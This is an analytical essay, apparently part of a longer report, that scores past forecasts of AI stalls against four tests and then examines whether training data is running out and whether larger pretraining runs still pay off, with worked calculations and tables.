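| Dreyfus, 1965: rule-based AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Accurate |
| ALPAC, 1966: automatic translation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Accurate |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: networks with more layers | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Failed |
| Lighthill, 1973: general-purpose programs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Accurate |
| Schank, 1984: the corporate AI boom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Accurate |
| Marcus, 2018: deep learning | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Failed |
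| Piekniewski, 2018: an AI winter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Failed |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020: deep learning along current lines | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Not counted |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022: growth in training compute | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Not counted |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Failed |

The totals below exclude two rows. Thompson and colleagues made their forecast conditional on methods staying the same, and methods changed. Lohn and Musser were right, but their forecast was about an input to AI, not its capability. The table omits McDermott's five-year scenario from 1984 because he thought it unlikely.

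ALPAC's row shows how the scores work for an accurate forecast. The "semantic barrier" is a cause, and the committee examined one substitute for a program that understands text, having people edit the output. But nobody could measure how much understanding a program had or needed, so the mechanism score is 1. "No immediate or predictable prospect" sets no date, so timing scores 0, although a more generous scorer might give it 1. The economics score is the easiest to justify. Besides comparing prices, the committee observed in its chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* that the $20 million spent on the research was more than the government spent on translation in a year. The forecast counts as accurate because useful automatic translation of general text took decades.

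Piekniewski's row records a failed forecast. He scores 1 for cause because he blamed the coming winter on deep learning falling short of its promises, but some of his evidence was weak. In the version of the essay that VentureBeat published, *The AI winter is well on its way*, he counted the tweets of prominent researchers and found that Andrew Ng's had fallen from 0.802 a day in 2016 to 0.263 a day by May 2018. That measures publicity, and neural networks can improve while publicity falls. Five months later, in a follow-up post, *AI winter*, Piekniewski (2018) reported nearly a quarter of a million views and took the essay's popularity as near-proof that people doubted the hype, which was also evidence about opinion. He scores 1 for economics because he mentioned that Tesla was selling a self-driving option that depended on a future software update, but he did not compare costs with revenue.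 He gave no date, and deep learning kept improving.

### What the table supports

Only the economics test usefully separates the accurate forecasts from the failed ones in the expected direction. Three of the four accurate forecasts score at least 1 on it, compared with one of the four failed ones. Naming a cause makes little difference, since all four accurate forecasts and three of the failed ones named one. The timing test shows almost nothing because Lighthill's was the only one of the eight forecasts to give a date.

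The scope test even favors the failed forecasts, since three of them score 2 and only one accurate forecast does. A narrow claim leaves less room for error, but narrowness doesn't help when the claim is about a method that is about to improve, as Marcus's was.

A much cruder rule, rejecting every stall forecast about neural networks and accepting the rest, does better than any of the tests. It sorts all eight forecasts in the table correctly, because every accurate one was mainly about programs whose rules people wrote by hand and every failed one was about neural networks. This is a serious weakness in the table. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and the table has no example of an accurate stall forecast about them, so it can't show what one would look like.

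Hindsight is another problem because it affects both which forecasts are chosen and how they are scored. People tend to remember a forecast if it came true, started a quarrel or preceded a funding cut. Muehlhauser found the same problem with predictions of human-level AI. About 70% of the forecasts in one collection of 65 came from three groups of people, and he suspected the collectors had included what was easy for them to find.

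A forecast's score also depends on who grades it. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to grade 172 predictions about 2009 from a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". A review that Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging a forecast by what the forecaster wrote at the time and ignoring later explanations, so the table treats Marcus's 2022 essay as a forecast of a wall and not as a claim about AGI. Hindsight can still affect the scores, because anyone who scores the essay already knows what happened next. But the scale and the scores are open, so a sceptic can change a score and see how much the result depends on it.

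### A small calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change someone's mind. In terms of odds, it is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{accurate})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{failed})}$$

The fraction is the pass rate of accurate forecasts divided by the pass rate of failed ones. Suppose someone gives a new stall forecast a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that it scores at least 1 for economics. In the table, 3/4 of the accurate forecasts and 1/4 of the failed ones pass at that level, so the fraction is 3. The odds triple to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

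The 20% is only an illustration. Half of the counted forecasts were accurate, but that share reflects which forecasts people remember, so it would be a poor starting point.

Rates based on four cases each are also too extreme. If Piekniewski had not mentioned Tesla's customers, no failed forecast would have passed. The fraction would be infinite, and the calculation would treat any forecast that mentioned a price as certain to come true. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each group. The rates become 4/6 and 2/6, the fraction falls to 2, and the probability is 33% after a pass and 11% after a fail.

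Changing one score by one point can change the result a lot. Marcus's 2022 essay in Nautilus opens with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton telling a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", then describes the situation in 2022. A lenient scorer could count this as evidence about deployment and raise the essay's economics score to 1, which would lower the result from 33% to 25%. Reducing Piekniewski's score to 0 would instead raise it to 50%, and reclassifying Dreyfus as a failure would raise it to 41%. All three results are above the starting figure of 20%, so the table gives some reason to take a forecast more seriously if it considers costs and returns, but it doesn't justify a precise number.

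Even a much larger record can mislead. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander examined a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. When he graded it several years later, they had been too early on six and too late on six, and looked very well calibrated. But the forecasts from a 2022 repeat of the survey, with mostly different researchers, were poor. AI reached nine of the milestones sooner than the new group expected. Eight of those fell outside the range they were 90% sure of, and some of the nine had already happened when they answered. Alexander suspects that people tend to name a span of years that sounds reasonable, no matter when they are asked, and that those spans happened to suit 2016. Eight stall forecasts are weaker evidence still, and the features they share could easily be coincidences of when they were made.

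Working out a fraction for each of the four tests and multiplying them together would count some of the evidence more than once, because the tests overlap. For example, a forecaster who calculates the cost of translating a thousand words has also found something to measure, and one who predicts when money will run out has to give a date. It is safer to update on one test and use the other scores to describe what the forecast claims.

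### Forecasts that may cause a stall

ALPAC and Lighthill were advising the people who paid for the research, so they may have helped to cause the stalls they described. A letter from Harvey Brooks at the front of ALPAC's report explains that its chairman, John Pierce, wrote a separate statement supporting computational linguistics because there was a fear that the report, read alone, might end funding for that field too. The danger was real, because most funded research on language processing at the time aimed at full-scale machine translation (Hutchins 1996). Lighthill acknowledged that his readers could strongly influence the future of AI in Britain. He also predicted that if work on "building robots" kept failing, that area would lose its prestige and eventually its funding.

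This objection is a particular problem for the economics test. Funders want to know about costs, so forecasts that discuss costs are often the ones that can lead them to stop funding.

There is a good reply in Lighthill's case. He was advising a British council, but his forecast covered the whole world, and no highly general system had appeared anywhere by 2000. American researchers still had support during that time. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that the promise of applications sustained overall funding in the 1970s and called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

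The reply is weaker for ALPAC, whose sponsors were major funders of the work it reviewed. The cuts cannot explain the poor results in ALPAC's price comparisons and reading tests, which came before them, but they may explain part of what happened afterwards. Leaving out ALPAC lowers the 33% to 31%, and leaving out Lighthill as well lowers it to 27%. The evidence for the economics test is weaker without these two cases, but it does not depend entirely on them.

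### Two earlier reviews of AI forecasts

Armstrong and colleagues cover predictions of every kind, including optimistic ones. They sort them into four types: timelines and outcomes, conditional scenarios, plans, and claims about particular problems or the field as a whole. They also ask whether the forecaster relied on a causal model, an extrapolated trend, comparison with similar cases, philosophical argument, or the judgement of an expert or a non-expert. They trust explicit models more than intuition. One reason is that experts' dates varied about as much as non-experts' in a collection of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, with standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

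Much of their advice matches the four tests. They extract a falsifiable claim from each prediction, which means settling its scope and timing, and they look for hidden assumptions, such as that an input has no substitute. They have no separate test for economics, but they add a useful check that the four tests lack, which is whether a model would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They call this counterfactual resiliency.

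Lighthill's mechanism passes this check easily because the number of combinations grows the same way in any history, but ALPAC's price comparison fails because it depended on what translators and computers cost in the 1960s. Victor Yngve told the committee that if fully automatic translation proved possible at all, advances in computers would make it economical. A forecast based on costs can therefore be right at first and go out of date when prices change.

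Armstrong and colleagues conclude that their own tools provide "only weak evidence". Their main example is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. The proposal came from leading experts, including McCarthy, Minsky and the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had a carefully divided plan and expected a significant advance in a single summer. Dreyfus was an outsider arguing from philosophy, but his forecast proved much better. The four tests would not have shown that his forecast was better either, since he scores 2 out of 8, the same as Piekniewski.

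Muehlhauser read histories of AI, traced many predictions to their original sources, and asked whether he would have believed the sceptics at the time. He did not score the forecasts. He guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study he might have been swept up in the early optimism, but that with more than 40 he would probably have sided with doubters such as Shannon and Pierce. He admits he cannot know, because he can't read Dreyfus without knowing what happened over the next 50 years.

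Still, his review shows that some people reached sceptical conclusions without hindsight. Shannon wrote in 1963 that first-rate machine translation would need some notion of meaning, which would be a formidable step. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy told Pierce that his picture of computing was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Pierce therefore had doubts about AI well before he chaired ALPAC.

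Checking the sources can also reveal problems that no scoring scheme would catch. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". The forecast would score 2 for timing, but Minsky said the magazine's reporter had made up the quote.

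## Whether training data is running out

Language models learn mostly from text written by people and posted on the web. Developers' use of this text is growing much faster than the supply. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues concluded that public human-written text cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade. If trends continue, they expect the largest training runs to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, told Fortune (2024) that "there is a serious bottleneck here".

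This is the strongest dated version of the claim, and people still make it. In October, 姚 (2026) repeated the same range of years in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, and quoted the 2026 International AI Safety Report on the finite supply of high-quality language data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a Stanford panel said in November that scaling is hitting limits.

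### How the estimate works

Villalobos and colleagues compared the amount of usable public text with the amount that the largest training runs consume.

They began with the number of pages in Google's index. They chose words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, searched for each one, and worked out from the number of results how many pages the index must hold. The answer was about 250 billion. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

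$$250\times10^{9}\times\frac{7000}{4}\approx 4.4\times10^{14}$$

or 440 trillion tokens. The researchers gave each of these numbers a range instead of a fixed value, and their simulation produced a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is poor training material, and they judged from experiments with filtered web text that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without much loss of performance. A model can also learn something from reading the same text again. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could multiply a dataset's effective size by 3 to 15, but the top of that range would require very many passes, so they capped the multiplier at 5. Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, puts the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with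 a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, since 510 trillion tokens times 20% usable times 3 for repetition is 306 trillion.

For consumption, they started from the largest datasets of 2024, at around 10 trillion tokens, and a historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year. They also made a second projection from training compute. If compute C is 6 × N × D and a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, then N is D/20 and

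$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

They gave the two projections equal weight. The median crossing comes when datasets reach about 400 trillion tokens, which by this formula corresponds to a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Growing from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens at 2.4 times a year takes 4.2 years, from 2024 to 2028.

The wide uncertainty about the size of the stock has only a modest effect on when it would run out, because consumption grows exponentially. A stock ten times larger would last only 2.6 years longer. For the same reason, the researchers found that adding private messages and closed social networks, even if law and privacy allowed it, would delay the date by only about a year and a half.

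Developers' choices also affect how soon the text runs out. Another Epoch AI page gives the growth of language datasets as 3.7 times a year, which would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.8. Overtraining, which means training a small model on extra text to save on running costs, also uses up the stock faster. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, a run of the same compute needs about 2.2 times the text. Epoch AI calculated that fivefold overtraining would bring the crossing forward to 2027, and that hundredfold overtraining would have brought it forward to 2025.

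### Why the date moved

The first version of the paper, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave a much earlier date. It treated high-quality text as a separate, smaller stock of books, scientific papers, news, code, Wikipedia and web pages that had passed some filter, such as votes from readers. It estimated this stock at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, and predicted that developers would exhaust it before 2026. Its two projections both had medians in 2024.

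Consumption grew roughly as forecast. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of the entire high-quality stock. Data did not run out, because the estimate had defined good text too narrowly. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than hand-picked collections, which made the stock about five times larger. They had also found that models could train on the same text several times, which added a factor of two to five. Together these increase the effective supply 10 to 25 times, which delays exhaustion by 2.6 to 3.7 years if consumption grows 2.4 times a year. This explains most of the shift in the forecast date from 2024 to 2028.

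The stock of training data therefore depends on methods as well as on how much text the web contains. Better filters enlarged it about fivefold, and repeated passes over the same text at least doubled it again, without any new writing. An estimate made today could be too low for the same reason, or too high if repetition works less well for very large models than it did in small experiments.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, brought the date forward again. It estimated that datasets were growing 2.7 times a year and that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027. It was still more optimistic than the 2024 paper, arguing under the heading "Data won't run out by 2030" that developers could turn to synthetic data and to images, audio and video. Epoch AI thought these other media might enlarge the public stock by ten times or more, though it was unsure how to convert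 a second of video into an equivalent amount of text. The 2024 paper had concluded that there was too little image and video data to prevent a bottleneck. The two forecasts differ less than they appear to, because a tenfold increase would last only 2.3 years at that rate of growth. Epoch AI left open whether video can teach a model to reason or write software as well as text does.

The researchers never forecast a stall in AI. After polling their own team, they estimated in *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), a post that accompanied the first version, about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. In the 2024 paper, they said developers would likely overcome the bottleneck. Even a fixed dataset would not stop progress at once. Using the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, Epoch AI calculated that a developer stuck at 300 trillion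 tokens could keep enlarging the model and, before reaching a plateau, gain as much as it would from about a hundred times more compute.

### "Peak data" and the closing of the web

The slogan "peak data" comes from a talk that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He said that the field had reached peak data, compared training data to fossil fuel, and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end. He gave no date, and he named synthetic data, agents and inference compute as possible successors.

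The phrase has since spread. According to the website Data Stewards, the AI Index Report 2026 describes growing concern about peak data among leading researchers and mentions projections that data will be depleted between 2026 and 2032. Villalobos and colleagues gave the same years, and 姚 attributes them to Epoch AI, so the repetition adds little independent evidence.

Text, unlike oil, isn't used up when a company trains on it, so the comparison with fuel is also misleading in one respect. 刘 and 段 (2026), in *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌*, make this point and argue that the shortage is of text that developers can legally obtain. Social platforms no longer let companies collect their users' posts for free, and some news publishers that first sued now sell licences. Reddit's agreement with Google is worth about $60 million a year, and News Corp's with OpenAI more than $250 million over five years. Lorica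 (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, likewise describes a web where the information exists but access to it increasingly comes with conditions.

This is a real weakness in the estimate, because the size of Google's index doesn't show how much of the text developers have permission to use. A website that blocks crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically, shrinks the usable stock even though its pages remain public. But text that developers have to pay for is still available. Villalobos and colleagues put all the text on Reddit at very roughly 600 billion tokens, so Google pays about a hundredth of a cent per token per year. At that rate, a licence for 100 trillion tokens would cost about $10 billion a year. That is far too much for a university or a small company, but the largest developers could perhaps afford it, since they spend tens of billions on compute, according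 to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The calculation is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and it assumes that millions of site owners would sell at Reddit's price.

A narrower claim is that training data is running out in particular languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that share applied to the 510 trillion tokens, under 7 trillion would be in Chinese before any filtering. But *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites experiments on bilingual models in which high-quality text in a second language partly substituted for scarce text in the first.

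### Reading the same text again

The easiest response to a shortage is to train on the same data several times, in passes called epochs. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to about four passes. Further passes gave useful gains until about 16, and the gains had ended by around 40.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) gives a simple version of the rule behind these results. If the first pass over n tokens is worth n, the second is worth nδ, the third nδ², and so on, where δ is a number slightly below 1. The total after k passes is

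$$n\,(1+\delta+\dots+\delta^{k-1})=n\,\frac{1-\delta^{k}}{1-\delta}$$

and it can never exceed n/(1 − δ). Setting δ to 14/15, for instance, gives a limit of 15 times the original data, the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues considered. Four passes are then worth 3.6 times the data, 16 passes about 10 times, and 40 passes about 14 times.

Too many passes over the same data can make a model worse, whereas this rule implies that extra passes are at worst useless. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports that loss eventually starts to rise, as the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measured the damage by predicting the loss as if every repeated token were new and subtracting this from the actual loss. The gap grew more than proportionally with the number of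 repeats. It also grew faster for larger models and smaller datasets, which is a problem for a company that plans to train a very large model on a fixed stock of data.

Some of the damage comes from poor training settings, however. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on very little text. They tested strong weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero throughout training and so discourages memorisation. With 100 million distinct tokens, this lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42, once they had also tuned the number of passes and the learning rate. They then hid random words in a second copy of each passage and trained the model on both copies. They estimated that this brought a further gain equivalent to having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

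Xu and colleagues' results also cast doubt on Epoch AI's reassuring calculation about enlarging a model without adding data. In the Hoffmann formula, a shortage of text adds the same amount to the loss whatever the model's size. Xu and colleagues found that the penalty grew with model size, so a developer with a fixed dataset may reach the plateau sooner than the formula implies. It is hard to say how much sooner, because their experiments used at most 400 million distinct tokens, and a frontier developer could collect hundreds of thousands of times more.

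A worked example shows how much four passes would achieve at the frontier. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that had been pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed 41 trillion tokens. A run ten times larger would need √10, or about 3.2, times as many:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\times 5\times10^{27}}\approx 1.29\times10^{14}$$

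The training run needs 129 trillion tokens. If a fifth of the indexed web is usable, 102 trillion tokens are available, so a single pass falls short by about a fifth. Four passes provide 408 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 370 trillion after the discount for repetition, which is nearly three times what the run needs.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Passes over 102 trillion tokens | Passes if overtrained fivefold |
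|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 trillion | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | 4.0 | 8.9 |

Repeating data therefore provides easily enough tokens for the next tenfold increase in compute, and barely enough for the one after that. Epoch AI puts compute growth at about five times a year, so the combined hundredfold increase would take a little under three years. Having enough tokens also depends on access to something like Google's index. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens before filtering, and a developer who could use only a fifth of that, with no other source, would need five passes for the 129-trillion-token run.

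### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's systems reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. By contrast, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It is harder to establish whether a model learns anything from text that another model wrote.

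The best-known reason for doubt is model collapse. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. This happens because rare things gradually disappear from the text while common ones remain. For example, suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease. A model that imitates the collection perfectly and writes a thousand new documents has a 37% chance of never mentioning the disease (0.999 to the power 1,000). If that happens and the next model is trained only on the new documents, neither it nor any model after it can learn that the disease exists.

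姚 warns that the large amount of machine-written text on the web could cause future models to collapse. The usual reply is that developers have no reason to throw away the human originals, so the information in them would remain in the collection. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which combining human and synthetic text reduced the problem, though they describe the evidence as mixed and say that such measures help only to some extent. Developers can also draw on archives from before chatbots were common. The risk of collapse is therefore a good argument against training on synthetic text alone, but a much weaker one against adding some to human text.

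*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rewritten text to add to training data. A model produces this text by turning a human document into another form, such as a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. The paper extended the Hoffmann formula with a term for the share of rewritten tokens and another for the harm from repeating human text, and it counted the compute spent on rewriting as part of the budget.

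In their first set of experiments, human text was plentiful and they used an existing model, SmolLM2, to rewrite it. The best share of rewrites for general web text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training compute to 32% at 10²² FLOP. They tested the 32% share by training four models with shares of 0%, 32%, 50% and 100%. The 32% model did best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. It also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2 did, with a tenth of the training compute, so the rewriter's ability did not limit the new model's.

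Not all of these gains are evidence against a data limit, because SmolLM2's rewrites gave the new models indirect access to more human text. SmolLM2 had learned from 11 trillion tokens, including specialised collections of code and mathematics that the new models never saw directly. The biggest improvement came on programming languages, where the rewrites could pass on some of that knowledge.

The researchers' other experiments avoid this problem. They used only 5 billion tokens of human text, and each rewriter was the same size as the model it produced text for and was trained on those same 5 billion tokens. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained repeatedly on the human text alone, its loss got worse after three passes. Adding rewrites beat the best result from human text alone at every size they tried, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest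 model would have needed 60 billion tokens, so the experiment simulated a twelvefold shortage. It is the most direct evidence that synthetic text can ease a data limit, although the models were far smaller than frontier models.

Rewriting adds a moderate amount of compute. According to the paper, a rewriter as large as the model being trained adds about 21% if 32% of the tokens are rewrites. AI companies already devote around 20% of their compute to generating data of all kinds, according to guesses reported by Transformer.

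However, rewriting a document cannot add facts that nobody has written down. Models can go beyond rewriting in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and discard the bad ones, and in the graded tasks used in reinforcement learning. 刘 and 段 argue that in fields without such a check, synthetic data often just amplifies noise.

This has shifted part of the argument from web text to expert knowledge. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that much of what a model would need in order to do AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed thinks that even if every employee of a chip company wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the recordings and learning to use them would take months or years. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, replies that people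 learn from far less data than models do, so better learning methods must be possible, and that "the market economy will find a way". Reed's claim is harder to refute than the one about web text, but also harder to test, because nobody has estimated how many tokens of expert judgement a model needs.

### Choosing better text

Developers can also try to get more from each token by choosing better data. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expected little gain from this. They cited one study in which careful selection helped about as much as a 20% larger dataset, and another in which it helped less than tripling the data.

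Patel and Han (2026) reached a very different figure in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which consists of pages that another model had selected as useful from a far larger crawl. Because loss is hard to compare across different training texts, they scored every model on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

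At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model trained on the 2019 text would have needed 12.0 times as much compute to reach the same score as one trained on the newer text. A model with the older design would have needed 3.7 times as much compute to match the newer design. The two gains were mostly independent, so better text helped old designs about as much as new ones.

If better data has driven most of the progress in pretraining, a data limit looks more serious, because further progress depends on finding more good data and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far. Patel and Han say the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data adds little. They also say they have no particular reason to expect this, and they did not test synthetic data.

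The experiment's small scale limits what it can show about a shortage. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's, needs only about 5.8 billion tokens at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Even OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so none of the models had to run out of text. The experiment therefore measured how much data quality helps when there is enough text.

At that size, developers must trade quality against quantity. Keeping the best 10% of the indexed web leaves 51 trillion tokens, so the 129-trillion-token run would need two and a half passes, while keeping 40% leaves 204 trillion, enough for the run in less than one pass. Patel and Han suspect that large models can absorb mediocre text that would waste a small model's limited capacity, in which case strict filtering could do more harm than good. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* summarises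 earlier work that supports them, which found that the benefit of filtering depends on the compute budget. Small runs probably also understate the value of model design, because many design changes since 2019 did less to save compute than to keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that small runs cannot reveal. The factor of 12 is therefore a poor guide to the value of better data selection at the frontier.

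### The claim on the four tests

The 2024 estimate scores 1 for its named mechanism. It identifies a measurable quantity, tokens of public human text, but the researchers who made it argue that developers will probably find substitutes. The experiments since then mostly support this argument, at least for the next one or two tenfold increases in compute.

The forecast scores 2 for paradigm scope, because it covers one input to one stage of training, and 2 for timing precision, because it gives a range of years, a number of tokens and a level of compute. It may still be hard to check, because some leading developers do not publish the size of their datasets.

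It scores 1 for deployment economics. The researchers put a price on human writing, and Epoch AI used a simple model of revenues and costs to estimate how far companies might overtrain, but neither compared the cost of licensed or synthetic text with what users would pay for the resulting model.

The total is 6 out of 8. Sutskever's version would get 3, with zeros for timing and economics. The 2024 estimate has the same four scores as the 2020 forecast by Thompson and colleagues, which was also conditional on methods staying the same.

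## Whether larger pretraining runs still pay off

Even with enough training text, a developer may find that a larger pretraining run improves its model too little to justify the cost. In November 2024, three news organisations reported that this was happening at the leading AI companies.

### The reports of November 2024

The Information wrote on November 9 that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was a much smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers doubted that it was reliably better at programming. But according to the article, Orion had matched GPT-4 after only about a fifth of its training. On November 11 Reuters described delays and disappointing results at laboratories that were trying to surpass GPT-4. On November 13 Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic's unreleased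 Claude 3.5 Opus beat the previous Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and running costs.

The articles relied mainly on unnamed sources, but Sutskever, who had left OpenAI six months earlier, told Reuters on the record that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that "the 2010s were the age of scaling". Reuters mentioned possible causes, including shortages of text and power, hardware failures during long runs, and the difficulty of judging a model before months of training have finished. It also described reasoning models as a way around the problem. The claim was about pretraining, and nobody in these articles forecast that AI as a whole would stop improving.

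Marcus took the reports as confirmation of the diminishing returns he had suspected in 2022, but the much stronger GPT-4 came out after he raised that suspicion. If returns did fall off in 2024, that was a different slowdown from the one he suspected in 2022.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied on social media that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that week that scaling would probably continue because he had seen it get past so many predicted obstacles, though he conceded that nobody could explain in theory why it worked. Both men ran companies whose investors were counting on further scaling, and neither published loss figures for his company's models. For the next two years, outsiders had only leaks and statements from interested parties to rely on.

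### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman had warned that it was not a reasoning model and would not top the benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, said it used roughly ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Marcus called it "a nothing burger", while Karpathy found it a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to.

The scores OpenAI published at the launch are more mixed. OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with the highest effort setting of o3-mini, a small reasoning model it had released a month earlier.

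| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $150 | $4.40 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on all three tests. The gain on factual questions is what a larger pretraining run should produce, because a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. But o3-mini did far better at mathematics for about 3% of the price per token. The saving per answer was smaller, because o3-mini writes out long reasoning and customers pay for those tokens too. Even so, few customers had a reason to choose GPT-4.5, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API that July.

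GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, so it isn't evidence that loss had stopped falling. But the improvement cost more than most users would pay.

### What a tenfold larger run should achieve

Whether a result is disappointing depends on what the scaling law predicted, and the published formula allows a rough calculation. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, it reads

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

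Take a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to outside estimates for GPT-4. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so

$$N=\sqrt{\frac{2\times10^{25}}{120}}\approx 4.1\times10^{11}$$

The smaller run uses 408 billion parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens. Its model-size penalty is 0.046 and its data penalty is 0.100, for a loss of 1.835. Ten times the compute allows √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters and tokens. That reduces the model-size penalty to 0.031 and the data penalty to 0.072, for a loss of 1.793. The larger run should therefore lower the loss by 0.042, or 2.3%.

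| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²³ | 41 billion | 0.8 trillion | 1.980 | |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 129 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.895 | 0.085 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 408 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.835 | 0.060 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 trillion | 26 trillion | 1.793 | 0.042 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 trillion | 82 trillion | 1.763 | 0.030 |

A fall of 0.042 raises the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token only from 16.0% to 16.6%. But the gain applies to every token and compounds, so over a passage of 100 tokens the larger model assigns the actual passage about 70 times the probability that the smaller one does.

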